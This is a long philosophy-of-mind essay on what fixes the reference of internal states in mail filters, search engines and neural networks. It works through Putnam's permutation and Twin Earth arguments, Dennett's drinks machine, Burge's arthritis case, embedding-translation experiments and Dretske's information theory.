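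Putnam's answer may have force against human language as a whole, but it has little against a mail filter. An investigator who suggests that a name in the log refers to b instead of a relies on her own words "a", "b" and "refers". She has described a rival reading only if those words have their ordinary referents, and in that case she can use "caused" in its ordinary sense too. So the permutation argument gives us no special reason to think that the filter's log is about the wrong messages. However, it is causation that excludes the permuted reading here, since success alone doesn't. Even causation doesn't fully settle what the labels refer to, because a message's sender, wording and server all contribute to its score.

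### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis limited the possible readings in another way. Some properties, such as having a particular electric charge, make the things that share them genuinely alike, while others are little more than arbitrary lists of things. Lewis called the first kind more natural and thought they were more eligible to be referred to, so that if two properties fit a word's use equally well, the word refers to the more natural one.

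On the permuted reading, "is spam" applies to one unwanted message and one welcome one, which may have nothing in common except their places in π. We have to define this group as "messages to which π sends a spam message", which is longer than "spam". But someone who started with a word for the permuted group could define spam as "messages that π sends into that group", which would give spam the longer definition. Lewis's reply therefore works only if some properties really are more natural than others, regardless of which words we start with. Lewis accepted this, but many philosophers don't.

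Eligibility helps much less against the more ordinary rival readings. Whether a recipient consented to a mailing is a complicated social fact, and coming from a certain group of servers may well be a more natural property. When the two readings fit the filter's record equally well, as they did for the first 10,000 messages, eligibility could favour the server reading. Someone who thinks the label refers to unsolicited mail would then need a further reason, such as the aims of the people who installed the filter.

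### Newman's objection

A label might instead get its referent from its relations to other labels. A search engine's vector for "dog" is presumably closer to its vector for "wolf" than to its vector for "teapot", and dogs are more like wolves than like teapots. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the standard definition of such a structural correspondence. It is a function $f$ from vehicles to things in the world that satisfies

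$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

for every pair of vehicles, where $V$ is a relation between vehicles, such as being close together, and $H$ is a relation between things.

The difficulty is that $H$ can be any relation. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman used this point against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose the "dog" and "wolf" vectors are close to each other and "teapot" is far from both. Suppose we then map "dog" to Paris, "wolf" to the number seven and "teapot" to your left shoe, and let $H$ be the relation that holds only between Paris and the number seven. This satisfies the definition. In general, if there are enough things, some relation among them has the required structure, because we can copy that structure from the vehicles. Saying that the world has *some* relation with that structure therefore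 tells us only about how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Structural correspondences are easy to find even among ordinary relations. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. If the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, then the first ratio corresponds to the second. Even a simple on–off detector therefore has a structural correspondence with its surroundings. Like most philosophers who discuss the subject, Artiga holds that a correspondence doesn't make something a representation unless a system uses it.

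### What structure can determine

Structure is much more informative once we specify the things and relations it must match. In the log example, suppose "arrived before" must keep its ordinary meaning. The permuted reading then fails because it turns the true sentence "b arrived before c" into the false claim that c arrived before a. Putnam's permutation preserves truth only if we may reinterpret the relations as well as the names.

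Whether a pattern of relations can map onto a given target in more than one way depends on its symmetries, the rearrangements that leave all its relations the same. Three labels whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are like a triangle with three unequal sides, which fits onto a copy of itself in only one way. A triangle with just two equal sides fits in two ways, and one with three equal sides fits in six.

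Suppose two one-to-one mappings, $f$ and $g$, both carry the labels onto the target and preserve the relations. Going from the labels to the target by $f$ and back by $g$ rearranges the labels without changing their relations, so it is a symmetry. If the only symmetry is the one that leaves every label where it is, $f$ and $g$ must be the same mapping.

This determines which label goes with which item in the target, but not what the target is. If another triangle has sides of the same lengths, the labels fit it equally well.

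### Rotating every embedding

We can also change the vectors in a search engine without affecting its results. A rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. For any two vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x \cdot y$$

Taking $y = x$ shows that lengths also stay the same. The cosine similarities are therefore unchanged, and so are the search rankings.

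In the earlier example, a query at (3, 4) had a similarity of 0.96 to a picture at (4, 3) and 0 to a picture at (4, −3). If we rotate all three points by 90 degrees, the query moves to (−4, 3) and the pictures to (−3, 4) and (3, 4). The similarities are still 0.96 and 0, but (3, 4), which used to encode the query, now encodes the picture that has a similarity of 0 to it.

Rotation works differently from Putnam's argument, which keeps the words and changes what they refer to. Rotation changes the vectors, and nothing about it suggests that their contents have changed. The new query vector still comes from the word "dog" and still selects the same pictures, much as a document keeps its meaning when someone changes the font. Rotation does show that no vector refers to dogs because of its coordinates alone, since (3, 4) can encode either the query or a picture, depending on the rest of the system.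 We would need another argument to show that the *contents* could differ while use stayed the same.

### Translating between networks without a dictionary

Two networks trained separately give the same text very different vectors. But if they arrange texts in the same pattern, and the pattern has no symmetries, it should be possible to match one network's vectors to the other's without knowing what any of them encode. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

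Vec2vec was trained on a million vectors from each of two networks, computed from different texts, so it had no matched pairs. It passes vectors from both networks through a shared space. A second set of networks learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they can't tell apart. Training also penalizes the translator if a vector changes after being translated there and back, or if translation changes the inner products between vectors.

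Jha and colleagues tested the method on batches of 8,192 new texts. Between text networks built on different underlying models, a translated vector's closest match was the correct one for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair. Untranslated vectors matched correctly about 0% of the time. When the researchers removed the penalty on inner products for one pair, accuracy fell from 91% to 0%, so preserving relations was essential. Training was unstable, however, and they reported the best of several attempts.

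Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar results with a much simpler method, which suggests that the networks' spaces are close to being rotations of one another. Dar groups each network's vectors into clusters, usually 20, and compares the centres of the clusters. If $S^A_{ij}$ is the similarity between centres $i$ and $j$ in one network and $S^B$ gives the similarities in the other, the method looks for the permutation π that maximises

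$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

This is a search over permutations like Putnam's, except that the relations have to keep their meaning, so most permutations fit badly. Dar then uses the matched clusters to estimate a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and refines it repeatedly. The resulting map matched 96% to 100% of texts to the correct vector. Finding this map took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

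These results make it unlikely that the spaces have large symmetries, at least for texts like those in the tests. The match was less reliable elsewhere. On medical records, vec2vec's accuracy between networks with different underlying models ranged from 1% to 60%. Between text networks and CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

### Reading a digit from the connections

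Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, asked whether we could tell what a network's parts stand for from the relations inside that network alone. His interest in the question comes from consciousness. One program can interpret a string of bits as a picture and another can interpret it as music, but a brain state in which someone sees a red square can't equally be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig argues that if brain states alone determine experience, they must represent their contents unambiguously. He proposes that the relations among a system's parts could make this possible, and measures ambiguity by $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation $I$ once we know the representation $R$. This is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, when ten digits are equally likely, and zero when only one is possible.

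Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit. He shuffled these neurons and calculated how similar their incoming connections were to one another. He then searched all 3,628,800 orderings for the one whose similarities best matched a reference, which he had made by averaging five networks whose neuron order he knew.

| Training | Output neurons identified correctly |
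|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Dropout means randomly switching off some neurons during training, here a fifth of those in the hidden layers. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. When Lässig used only two output neurons, accuracy was exactly at chance, as expected from the symmetry argument, because two neurons have only one similarity between them and swapping the neurons doesn't change that similarity.

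The networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well, but Lässig's attempts to identify their neurons from their connections had very different results. If internal relations fixed reference, the "3" neuron in a standard network would seem to refer less definitely than its counterpart in a dropout network, although both respond to 3s. Greater variation among the standard networks may explain the results better. The test measures how closely a network resembles the average of others, so a network with no symmetries could still match that average badly.

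Lässig considers the objection that his method is just another external decoder. He replies that it discovers a structure already in the networks, unlike a picture format, which is a convention. This is true of the pattern of similarities, but the digits' names come from the five reference networks. If Lässig had attached the names to those networks' neurons in a different order, the same connections would have given different answers. The method also chooses among ten given interpretations, so it can't determine whether a neuron refers to the digit 3 or to a shape that 3s usually have.

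Lässig's argument about consciousness has a similar gap. Even if brain states determine experience, it doesn't follow that the *relations* among their parts do, because some other feature of the brain might be responsible. He presents the role of relations as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that his networks are conscious.

### The same structure from a single pixel

Earlier experiments show how systems that respond to different things can have the same structure. Researchers often compare networks with brains using representational similarity analysis. They show both systems the same images, measure how much each system's responses differ for every pair of images, and check whether the two sets of differences correlate. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks to test what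 a high correlation means.

One network was trained normally to sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. Another was trained on photographs with a single pixel added to each, at a position that gave away the category. The ten positions were chosen so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between the categories in the normal network. The second network sorted photographs perfectly when the pixel was there and performed near chance when it wasn't. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its similarity score with the normal network was almost as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the positions didn't mirror the normal network's structure.

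Networks that relied entirely on a small white patch also matched recordings from monkeys' brains as closely as a network that recognised the objects did. Dujmović and colleagues inserted these clues themselves, so they didn't show that similar clues explain other published results.

The pixel network can't recognise a dog without the pixel, so its label for dogs seems to have more to do with a position in the image than with dogs. If internal structure were enough to fix reference, that label would refer to whatever the normal network's does. Photographs without the pixel revealed the difference between the networks at once, just as newsletters revealed the difference between the complaint and consent readings of the filter's label.

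Such a coincidence is less likely to explain vec2vec's success, because accidentally singling out one text among 8,192 is much harder than accidentally arranging ten pixels. But the networks in those tests might still agree because they all learned from similar writing, rather than because they all represent the same world.

### Can structure connect a language model to the world?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks this about models trained only on text. Several studies have found structural correspondences in such models, such as states for colour words that resemble one another in roughly the way the colours do, though the match is modest. Williams points out that the models may instead be using the statistics of how people write about colours. Since people tend to write about similar colours in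 similar ways, a match with the statistics would produce a match with the colours as a side effect.

He therefore sets two conditions. The model's processing must depend on the *relations* between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world. The match between a frog's neurons and some distant asteroids fails the second condition because it doesn't help the frog do anything. A search engine seems to satisfy the first, because it ranks pictures by how far their vectors are from the query's. A mail filter that only compares one score with a threshold is more like Artiga's cricket.

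Williams judges a language model's success by what its training rewarded, an approach he takes from theories that base content on a history of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. If developers then trained it further on people's ratings of its answers, its task could include giving correct answers, in which case "Warsaw" would be a failure.

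This doesn't separate the two kinds of model as cleanly as Williams suggests. Raters can reward only what they believe to be correct, and raters who hadn't heard about the move would approve of "Warsaw" too. The training might therefore favour a match with common belief rather than with the facts.

Williams thinks a model trained to predict text could still represent the world, because it might use a map of the real world to work out what people are likely to write. He proposes testing this where the world and the statistics disagree. For instance, people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match either the true capitals or the more common pairings, and see which change improves its performance more. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that pushing a model's states for cities away from the cities' true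 coordinates made its answers about their countries worse, but they didn't compare this with changes to the statistical pattern. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the world, but that the existing evidence doesn't settle whether they do.

Matching two models' spaces can't settle what their vectors refer to either. If we already know what the vectors in one space refer to, a match lets us apply that knowledge to the other. Jha and colleagues recovered information about private emails this way, by translating vectors from an unknown network into the space of a known one, but the information they recovered was text. If neither space has any connection to dogs beyond the way people write about them, the match doesn't add one. A reliable match between a text-only model and one that had learned from pictures would be better evidence of a common connection to the things themselves.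 CLIP learned from pictures, but its matches with the text networks were mostly poor, and in those tests it was encoding text.

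## Can things that a system cannot tell apart differ in what they mean to it?

In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an American drinks machine with a device for testing coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device sometimes rejects a good quarter, and it accepts worthless pieces of metal, called slugs, if they resemble quarters closely enough.

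A coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines couldn't distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. The designs and lettering differ, but the machines respond only to properties such as weight, thickness and diameter. The two coins are therefore indistinguishable in use, meaning that a machine responds to both in the same way throughout its task.

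### A drinks machine moves to Panama

While the machine is in the United States, Q means something like "here is a US quarter". Dennett thinks it means this only because the people who designed, built, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. The machine's physical workings are equally consistent with Q meaning "here is a quarter, a balboa or a slug", in which case accepting a slug would never be an error.

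Suppose the machine ends up in Panama and someone inserts a balboa. According to Dennett, what Q means then depends on how the machine got there. If the holder of the local soft-drink franchise picked the machine because it accepts balboas, accepting them is already its job, and it does that job correctly the first time. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, however useful the new owner soon finds it. Once the owner starts using it to accept balboas, later acceptances mean "here is a quarter-balboa".

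| Situation | What Q means | Accepting a US quarter | Accepting a balboa | Accepting a slug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work in the United States | US quarter | Correct | Error | Error |
| In Panama by mistake, first coin | Nothing settled | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Chosen for work in Panama | Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct | Error |

Nothing inside the device changes between the rows. Dennett imagines adding a counter that still shows more than 1.4 million coins from the machine's years in the United States. He thinks the counter makes no difference if the franchise holder chose the machine for balboas.

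The last row depends on what the owner wants. A quarter-balboa was officially worth 25 US cents, so an owner might be happy with either coin. In that case Q would presumably mean "a quarter or a quarter-balboa", and only slugs would cause errors.

### Water on Twin Earth

Most philosophers would accept something like this for a drinks machine. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued for the more surprising claim that a person's words can change their reference while everything inside the person stays the same. He published this eight years before his permutation argument.

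Putnam was attacking the assumptions that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state couldn't use a word with different extensions.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and rain consist of a different liquid, with a long chemical formula that he shortened to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before anyone knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word applied only to H₂O and his counterpart's only to XYZ. On his view, if Oscar had been handed a glass of XYZ and called it water, he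 would have been wrong, even though scientists would not have discovered the mistake for about fifty years.

(Oscar's body consists mostly of water, so his counterpart couldn't be an exact duplicate. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one of them, Twin Earth's "aluminum" pans are made of molybdenum.)

Putnam's explanation begins with how we teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says, "This is water." Let $W$ be any possible world, meaning any way things could have been. The lesson could set either of two standards:

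$$\text{(1)}\quad x \text{ in } W \text{ is water} \iff x \text{ is the same liquid as the sample in } W$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad x \text{ in } W \text{ is water} \iff x \text{ is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world}$$

By the first standard, XYZ would be water in a world where the glass held XYZ. Putnam thought speakers intend the second standard. Whether two liquids are the same depends on their underlying structure, which speakers may not know. Speakers' everyday ways of recognising water only pick out the local samples to which other liquids are compared. The reference of "water", like that of "here", therefore depends partly on where the speaker is.

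What a word refers to can also depend on other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) described a case in which only the community differs. A man has had arthritis for years and has many correct beliefs about it. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

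Next, Burge asks us to imagine the same man with the same body, pains and history of hearing and saying words, up to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear. This time, the doctors and dictionaries around him use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that nobody in this community uses the word to mean arthritis, and the man couldn't have picked up the idea anywhere else. He therefore has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he tells the doctor may well be true.

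Burge's conclusion applies to thoughts as well as words. A review of his collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses this to correct Putnam's slogan that "meanings" aren't in the head. For Burge, the two men have different thoughts in their heads, but we can't say which thoughts they are without mentioning the men's surroundings.

### From the same responses to different reference

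These arguments share a structure:

1. Two people have the same internal states and respond in the same way to everything they meet.
2. The samples from which they learned a word are of different kinds, or the experts around them apply the word differently.
3. The word applies to whatever is of the same kind as the samples, or to whatever the experts apply it to, even if the speaker would also apply it to other things.

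It follows that the word can have different extensions for the two people. Premises 1 and 2 merely describe the stories, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 3.

Putnam and Burge support premise 3 with facts about people. Putnam's speaker intends "water" to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction. Coin testers and mail filters do neither. Suppose two companies run identical filters on identical mail, but one company uses "spam" for mail sent without consent and the other for mail that recipients report. This resembles the arthritis case, except that the filters don't defer to anyone. To show that the filters' labels refer to different things, we would need another reason to accept premise 3, such as the companies' aims.

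Even among people, what counts as the same kind can be unclear. Dennett imagined a tribe with the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the gas they have encountered is methane, and they know no chemistry. If visitors show them acetylene and they call it glug, are they wrong? Methane and gaseous hydrocarbon are both natural kinds, and the second includes acetylene as well as methane. Putnam's view seems to require a fact about which kind they meant. Dennett thought there was no such fact until someone taught them the difference.

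That seems right about glug, but the example is a weaker objection to Putnam's verdict about water. H₂O and XYZ have no obvious kind in common except "liquid", which would also include gin. The verdict also depends on the local samples being uniform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, if some of the stuff that people on Earth called water had been H₂O and some XYZ, the word would have applied to both.

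### What the twins still have in common

Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on surroundings or history. Content that depends on them is called wide, and content that any exact duplicate of a person must share is called narrow. Externalism is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, but it has persistent opponents.

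One of them, Gabriel Segal, points to concepts of kinds that turned out not to exist, such as ghosts or phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. No samples could have given these concepts their content, yet people reasoned with them, and would have reasoned the same way if phlogiston had existed. This suggests that samples aren't needed to explain how people reason about water either. Segal thinks the patient has his own concept, which covers the thigh, and wrongly associates it with the word "arthritis". But then we would expect the patient to tell the doctor that he had meant something else, and in Burge's story he gives up his belief instead.

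Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology needs narrow content because what a person can cause depends only on what the person is like inside. An astronaut who easily lifts a 100-kilogram weight on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his counterpart gets XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other used to get. Fodor concluded that if content explains what they do, they must share that content.

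Burge replied that we often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. A heart differs from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. What the twins share may also explain their behaviour without being content. Egan argues in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* that computational states can play a central role in psychological explanation when described purely formally, without mentioning what they represent. An engineer would explain a coin tester this way, since a coin's weight and size account for each acceptance whether or not the coin is money.

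If there is narrow content, what is it? Oscar and his counterpart might share a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here". But "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide contents, and replacing them with further descriptions may only repeat the problem. Another proposal treats narrow content as a function from contexts to wide contents:

$$f(\text{Earth}) = \text{H}_2\text{O}, \qquad f(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ}$$

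The context has to include where a person acquired the concept, or Oscar's thoughts would change the moment he landed on Twin Earth. We could write a similar function for the coin tester that maps the United States to the US quarter and Panama to the balboa. But this would only restate the table above. We would still need Dennett's reasons, or someone else's, to know which values to put in it.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne go much further in their book *Narrow Content*. They argue that every version of the view that narrow content exists is either false or of no interest, according to Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021).

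### Is there a deeper fact?

Dennett once suggested the drinks machine to Fodor as a simple example of misrepresentation. Fodor said the example was irrelevant. He agreed with John Searle, a well-known critic of the idea that computers think, that such a device has only derived content. The philosopher Fred Dretske took a similar view of existing computers. Fodor, Searle and Dretske all thought human minds were different.

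To bring out the disagreement, Dennett imagined moving a person instead of a machine. Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and he sees one through a window. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought we can only ask which interpretation makes best sense of what Jones's states are for. If two interpretations do this equally well, he thought, no further fact makes one of them right.

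His main argument is another thought experiment. You want to see the 25th century, so you build a robot to keep your sleeping body safe until 2401. It must find energy, avoid danger, and bargain with other people's robots. It makes plans, learns from its errors, and can report on its own states. According to Fodor and Searle, its states would still have only derived content, because you designed it for your purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals, including us, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's content is derived because it is a survival machine, then our content is derived too.

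Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects that Dennett's argument assumes too much about natural selection. A programmer's design explains why a program's states have the content they have. If human content is derived in the same way, natural selection must at least partly explain why we have the minds we do. But some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why any individual organism has the traits it does. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait from its mother, in whom it arose by mutation, while an uncle without the trait dies. The mutation and the inheritance explain why the animal has the trait, and the uncle's death seems irrelevant. Nanay acknowledges that others reject this reasoning, at least where selection acts over many generations, but Dennett's argument works only if they are right.

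The objection affects only part of Dennett's position. His claim that some questions about reference have no answer doesn't depend on where minds came from, and the glug example doesn't mention evolution. But even if natural selection did design us, our content wouldn't necessarily be derived in the usual sense. Natural selection isn't a person with purposes, as Dennett emphasised, so it can't give our thoughts content the way an owner gives a drinks machine a job.

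Dretske's position is the most relevant to trained networks. He thought that people assign the coin tester its function, whereas an animal's internal states can acquire functions of their own through learning. He told Dennett that an artifact could in principle acquire original content, but couldn't have it when first created. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can misrepresent. Ordinary learning has no clear end, but a network's training often does, because engineers stop it and fix the weights. They may stop because they have run out of time or money, though, and it's hard to see why that should determine when errors become possible.

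### Fifty years on Inverted Earth

In Dennett's example, a new job can immediately change what Q means. In 1990, Ned Block described a more gradual change. *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism* (Speaks, 2007) sets out Block's story at length. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complement of its colour on Earth, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The colour words are also switched, so people call the yellow sky "blue". Scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, and leave you there in place of your counterpart. The lenses cancel the change in colours, so when you wake up, the sky looks blue, everyone calls it "blue", and you notice no difference.

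Block thought that on your first day you would be wrong to think that the sky was as blue as ever. After 50 years among these people and things, your thought would mean what theirs does, that the sky is yellow, and it would be true. He borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Martin Davies. If you could recognise Margaret Thatcher before the journey, you would at first mistake her double for her. Eventually, "That's Margaret Thatcher" would be about the double, so it would be correct.

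Block was arguing against the view that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. He held that the sky would look the same to you throughout, although your experience would come to represent yellow instead of blue. An opponent could reply that only your words would change their meaning, that nothing would change its meaning, or that the experience itself would change. But you would notice a sudden change in the experience, and Speaks asks what a gradual one would be like, since the sky would presumably have to look green for a while. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, divides the accounts into "Yes" and "No" views, according to whether they say the colour content of your visual experiences would change.

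With a search engine, we have no comparable reason to suppose that an experience stays the same, so that part of the dispute doesn't apply. We can still apply the idea that a label's reference could gradually change as the system spends time in new surroundings, even while the system goes on working as before.

### A search engine among lookalikes

The reedfinch is an invented bird with a northern and a southern species, which look identical in photographs and differ only in their genes. People in each region know only their own species and call it "reedfinch". Engineers train an image search engine on northern photographs and captions. For the query "reedfinch", 90 of its top 100 pictures show the northern bird and 10 show other, rather different birds. The engineers then move the engine south and, without changing its weights, use it to search a collection of southern photographs. For the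 same query, 90 of the top 100 pictures now show the southern bird.

| What the label refers to | Correct in the north | Correct in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Northern reedfinches | 90 | 0 |
| Southern reedfinches | 0 | 90 |
| Any bird that looks like a reedfinch | 90 | 90 |

If we extend Putnam's view to the engine, the training pictures are the samples, so the label refers to northern reedfinches and the engine gets nothing right on its first day in the south. It's less clear when the label's reference would change. Oscar's thoughts would shift over years of dealing with XYZ on Twin Earth, but he would also remember those dealings and talk about them, whereas an engine with fixed weights retains nothing from the pictures it ranks. If a shift in reference requires the new surroundings to leave some trace in the system, the label will refer to northern birds until engineers retrain the engine.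 If long use is enough, as in one reading of the Thatcher example, the reference could change without retraining. Retraining on a mixture of both birds would probably give the engine a label for both, as with a mixed supply of water and XYZ.

Dretske's view gives a similar result, provided that training counts as the right kind of learning. On a view like Burge's, the label might instead mean what its users understand by "reedfinch", so its meaning would change when southerners replace northerners as the users. But the engine doesn't defer to its users as the patient defers to his doctor, so this would be a fact about how the users interpret the label unless we had some further reason to attribute this meaning to the engine.

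For Dennett, the change comes when someone in the south chooses the engine for finding southern birds, which might happen before its first search. If an engineer merely copied it to the wrong server, the first search has no settled meaning. Searle could agree about the date, since he thinks any content the engine has comes from people, but he would deny that people's own content is derived in the same way. Someone who allows only narrow content would say that the label refers to anything that looks like a reedfinch, so its reference never changes. Someone who accepts both kinds of content could say that the wide content changes and the narrow content stays the same.

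Suppose success means that users click on the pictures and don't complain. Northern and southern users are equally satisfied, so this kind of success can't make the label refer to one species rather than the other. Someone who thinks such success settles reference should say that the label covers both. This position is consistent, but it requires rejecting premise 3 for search engines.

Such a person would also have trouble with Twin Earth. Suppose XYZ quenches thirst as well as water does. By Whyte's principle, Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass would then be true whichever liquid the glass held, since drinking either would succeed. To get Putnam's verdict, we would have to say that Oscar wants water itself and not just something to drink. Like the desire for real rather than imitation cherries, this desire already includes the distinction that success was supposed to help us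 draw.

Success can still separate some things that a system can't tell apart. Nothing in the coin tester distinguishes quarters from certain slugs, but slugs earn the owner no money. If success is the owner's income, Q can't refer to slugs. Balboas do earn the owner money in Panama, so income doesn't exclude them there. Success could also separate the two species of reedfinch if something depended on the difference. Suppose a conservation office used the engine to count the northern birds, and protected the wrong marsh whenever it counted southern ones. The office's success would then depend on the species in the photographs, but only because its staff already had a way to think about northern reedfinches.

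## Do the causes of an internal state settle what it refers to?

The northern and southern reedfinch look the same in a photograph, but only one of them was in front of the camera. In 1977, the philosopher Dennis Stampe discussed a similar case, a photograph of a woman called Judy who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she helped to cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe's paper was important in starting the current interest in causal theories, which explain what a state refers to by what produces it. Success semantics started instead with what happens when someone acts on the state.

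On the simplest causal theory, a state refers to whatever reliably causes it. If horses reliably activate a certain state in an image network, that state refers to horses. The theory suits AI systems because it doesn't depend on desires. Researchers can apply it by showing the network many pictures. It also rules out the permuted reading of the filter's log, as we have seen.

### Information and certainty

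Fred Dretske made the connection between a state and its causes more exact. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined what it takes for a signal $r$ to carry the information that an object $s$ has a property $F$:

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be fuel in it.

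Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (0.91) and the information that it is heavy (0.91), but not the information that it is red and heavy, because the probability of both might be only 0.83. Second, information could be lost in transmission. A copy might make the original 0.91 probable, and a copy of that copy might make the first copy 0.91 probable, but the second copy might make the original less than 0.9 probable. Third, if we draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red, so it seems odd to say that we have the information that it is.

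Few instruments are infallible, but Dretske thought we could treat some conditions as fixed. When we read a voltmeter, for example, we assign zero probability to its spring having gone soft. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes still thought Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1, though he didn't think the mistake ruined the general plan.

The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder.

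### Horses and cows in the dark

Neither theory leaves room for error. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows the example of a rock that hangs from a tree, with a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. If someone sprays the rock with a hose, it gets wet without any rain, but this isn't an error. The rock's wetness just doesn't carry the information that it is raining. Dretske accepted that, in general, false information is not a kind of information.

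Suppose horses activate a state in an image network, and so do cows in the dark. We would like to say that the state refers to horses and misrepresents the cow. But if the state refers to whatever reliably causes it, it refers to "horse or cow at night", and its response to the cow is correct. The face area's response to an electrical outlet would be correct for the same reason. We can turn any apparent error into a correct response by adding "or" and the unwanted cause to the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984.

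Dretske's definition gives the same result. Since the state sometimes occurs without a horse, it doesn't carry the information that there is a horse, even when there is one. If only horses and cows at night activate it, it carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow at night.

A thought can be caused by something it doesn't refer to, even when the thinker makes no error. The question "Which animal do jockeys ride?" may make you think of a horse, but you haven't mistaken the question for a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use a similar example to show that the disjunction problem can arise without a false belief.

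One response is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor asked why the state wouldn't then mean "horse in good light". He also asked why it should mean the same thing in the dark, where it might instead mean "horse or cow".

### Horses, light and pixels

When a horse activates the state, it reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixel values, and the network computes the state from those values. The horse, the light and the pixel values are all causes of the state. The problem of distance is the question of which one the state refers to.

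If a state refers to whatever causes it most reliably, it refers to the pixels rather than the horse. With fixed weights, the same pixels normally produce the same state, but a horse may not produce it if, for example, it is standing behind a tree. The pixels are also the stronger candidate under Dretske's definition of information. The state always carries the information that the pixels form one of the patterns that activate it, but it carries the information that there is a horse only if nothing other than a horse produces any of those patterns.

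In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat disjunction and distance as separate problems, and call the demand that a theory solve both "the hard problem". Even if no cow ever activated the horse detector, we would still have to decide whether it refers to the horse, the light or the pixels. Ruling out the light and the pixels would still leave open whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

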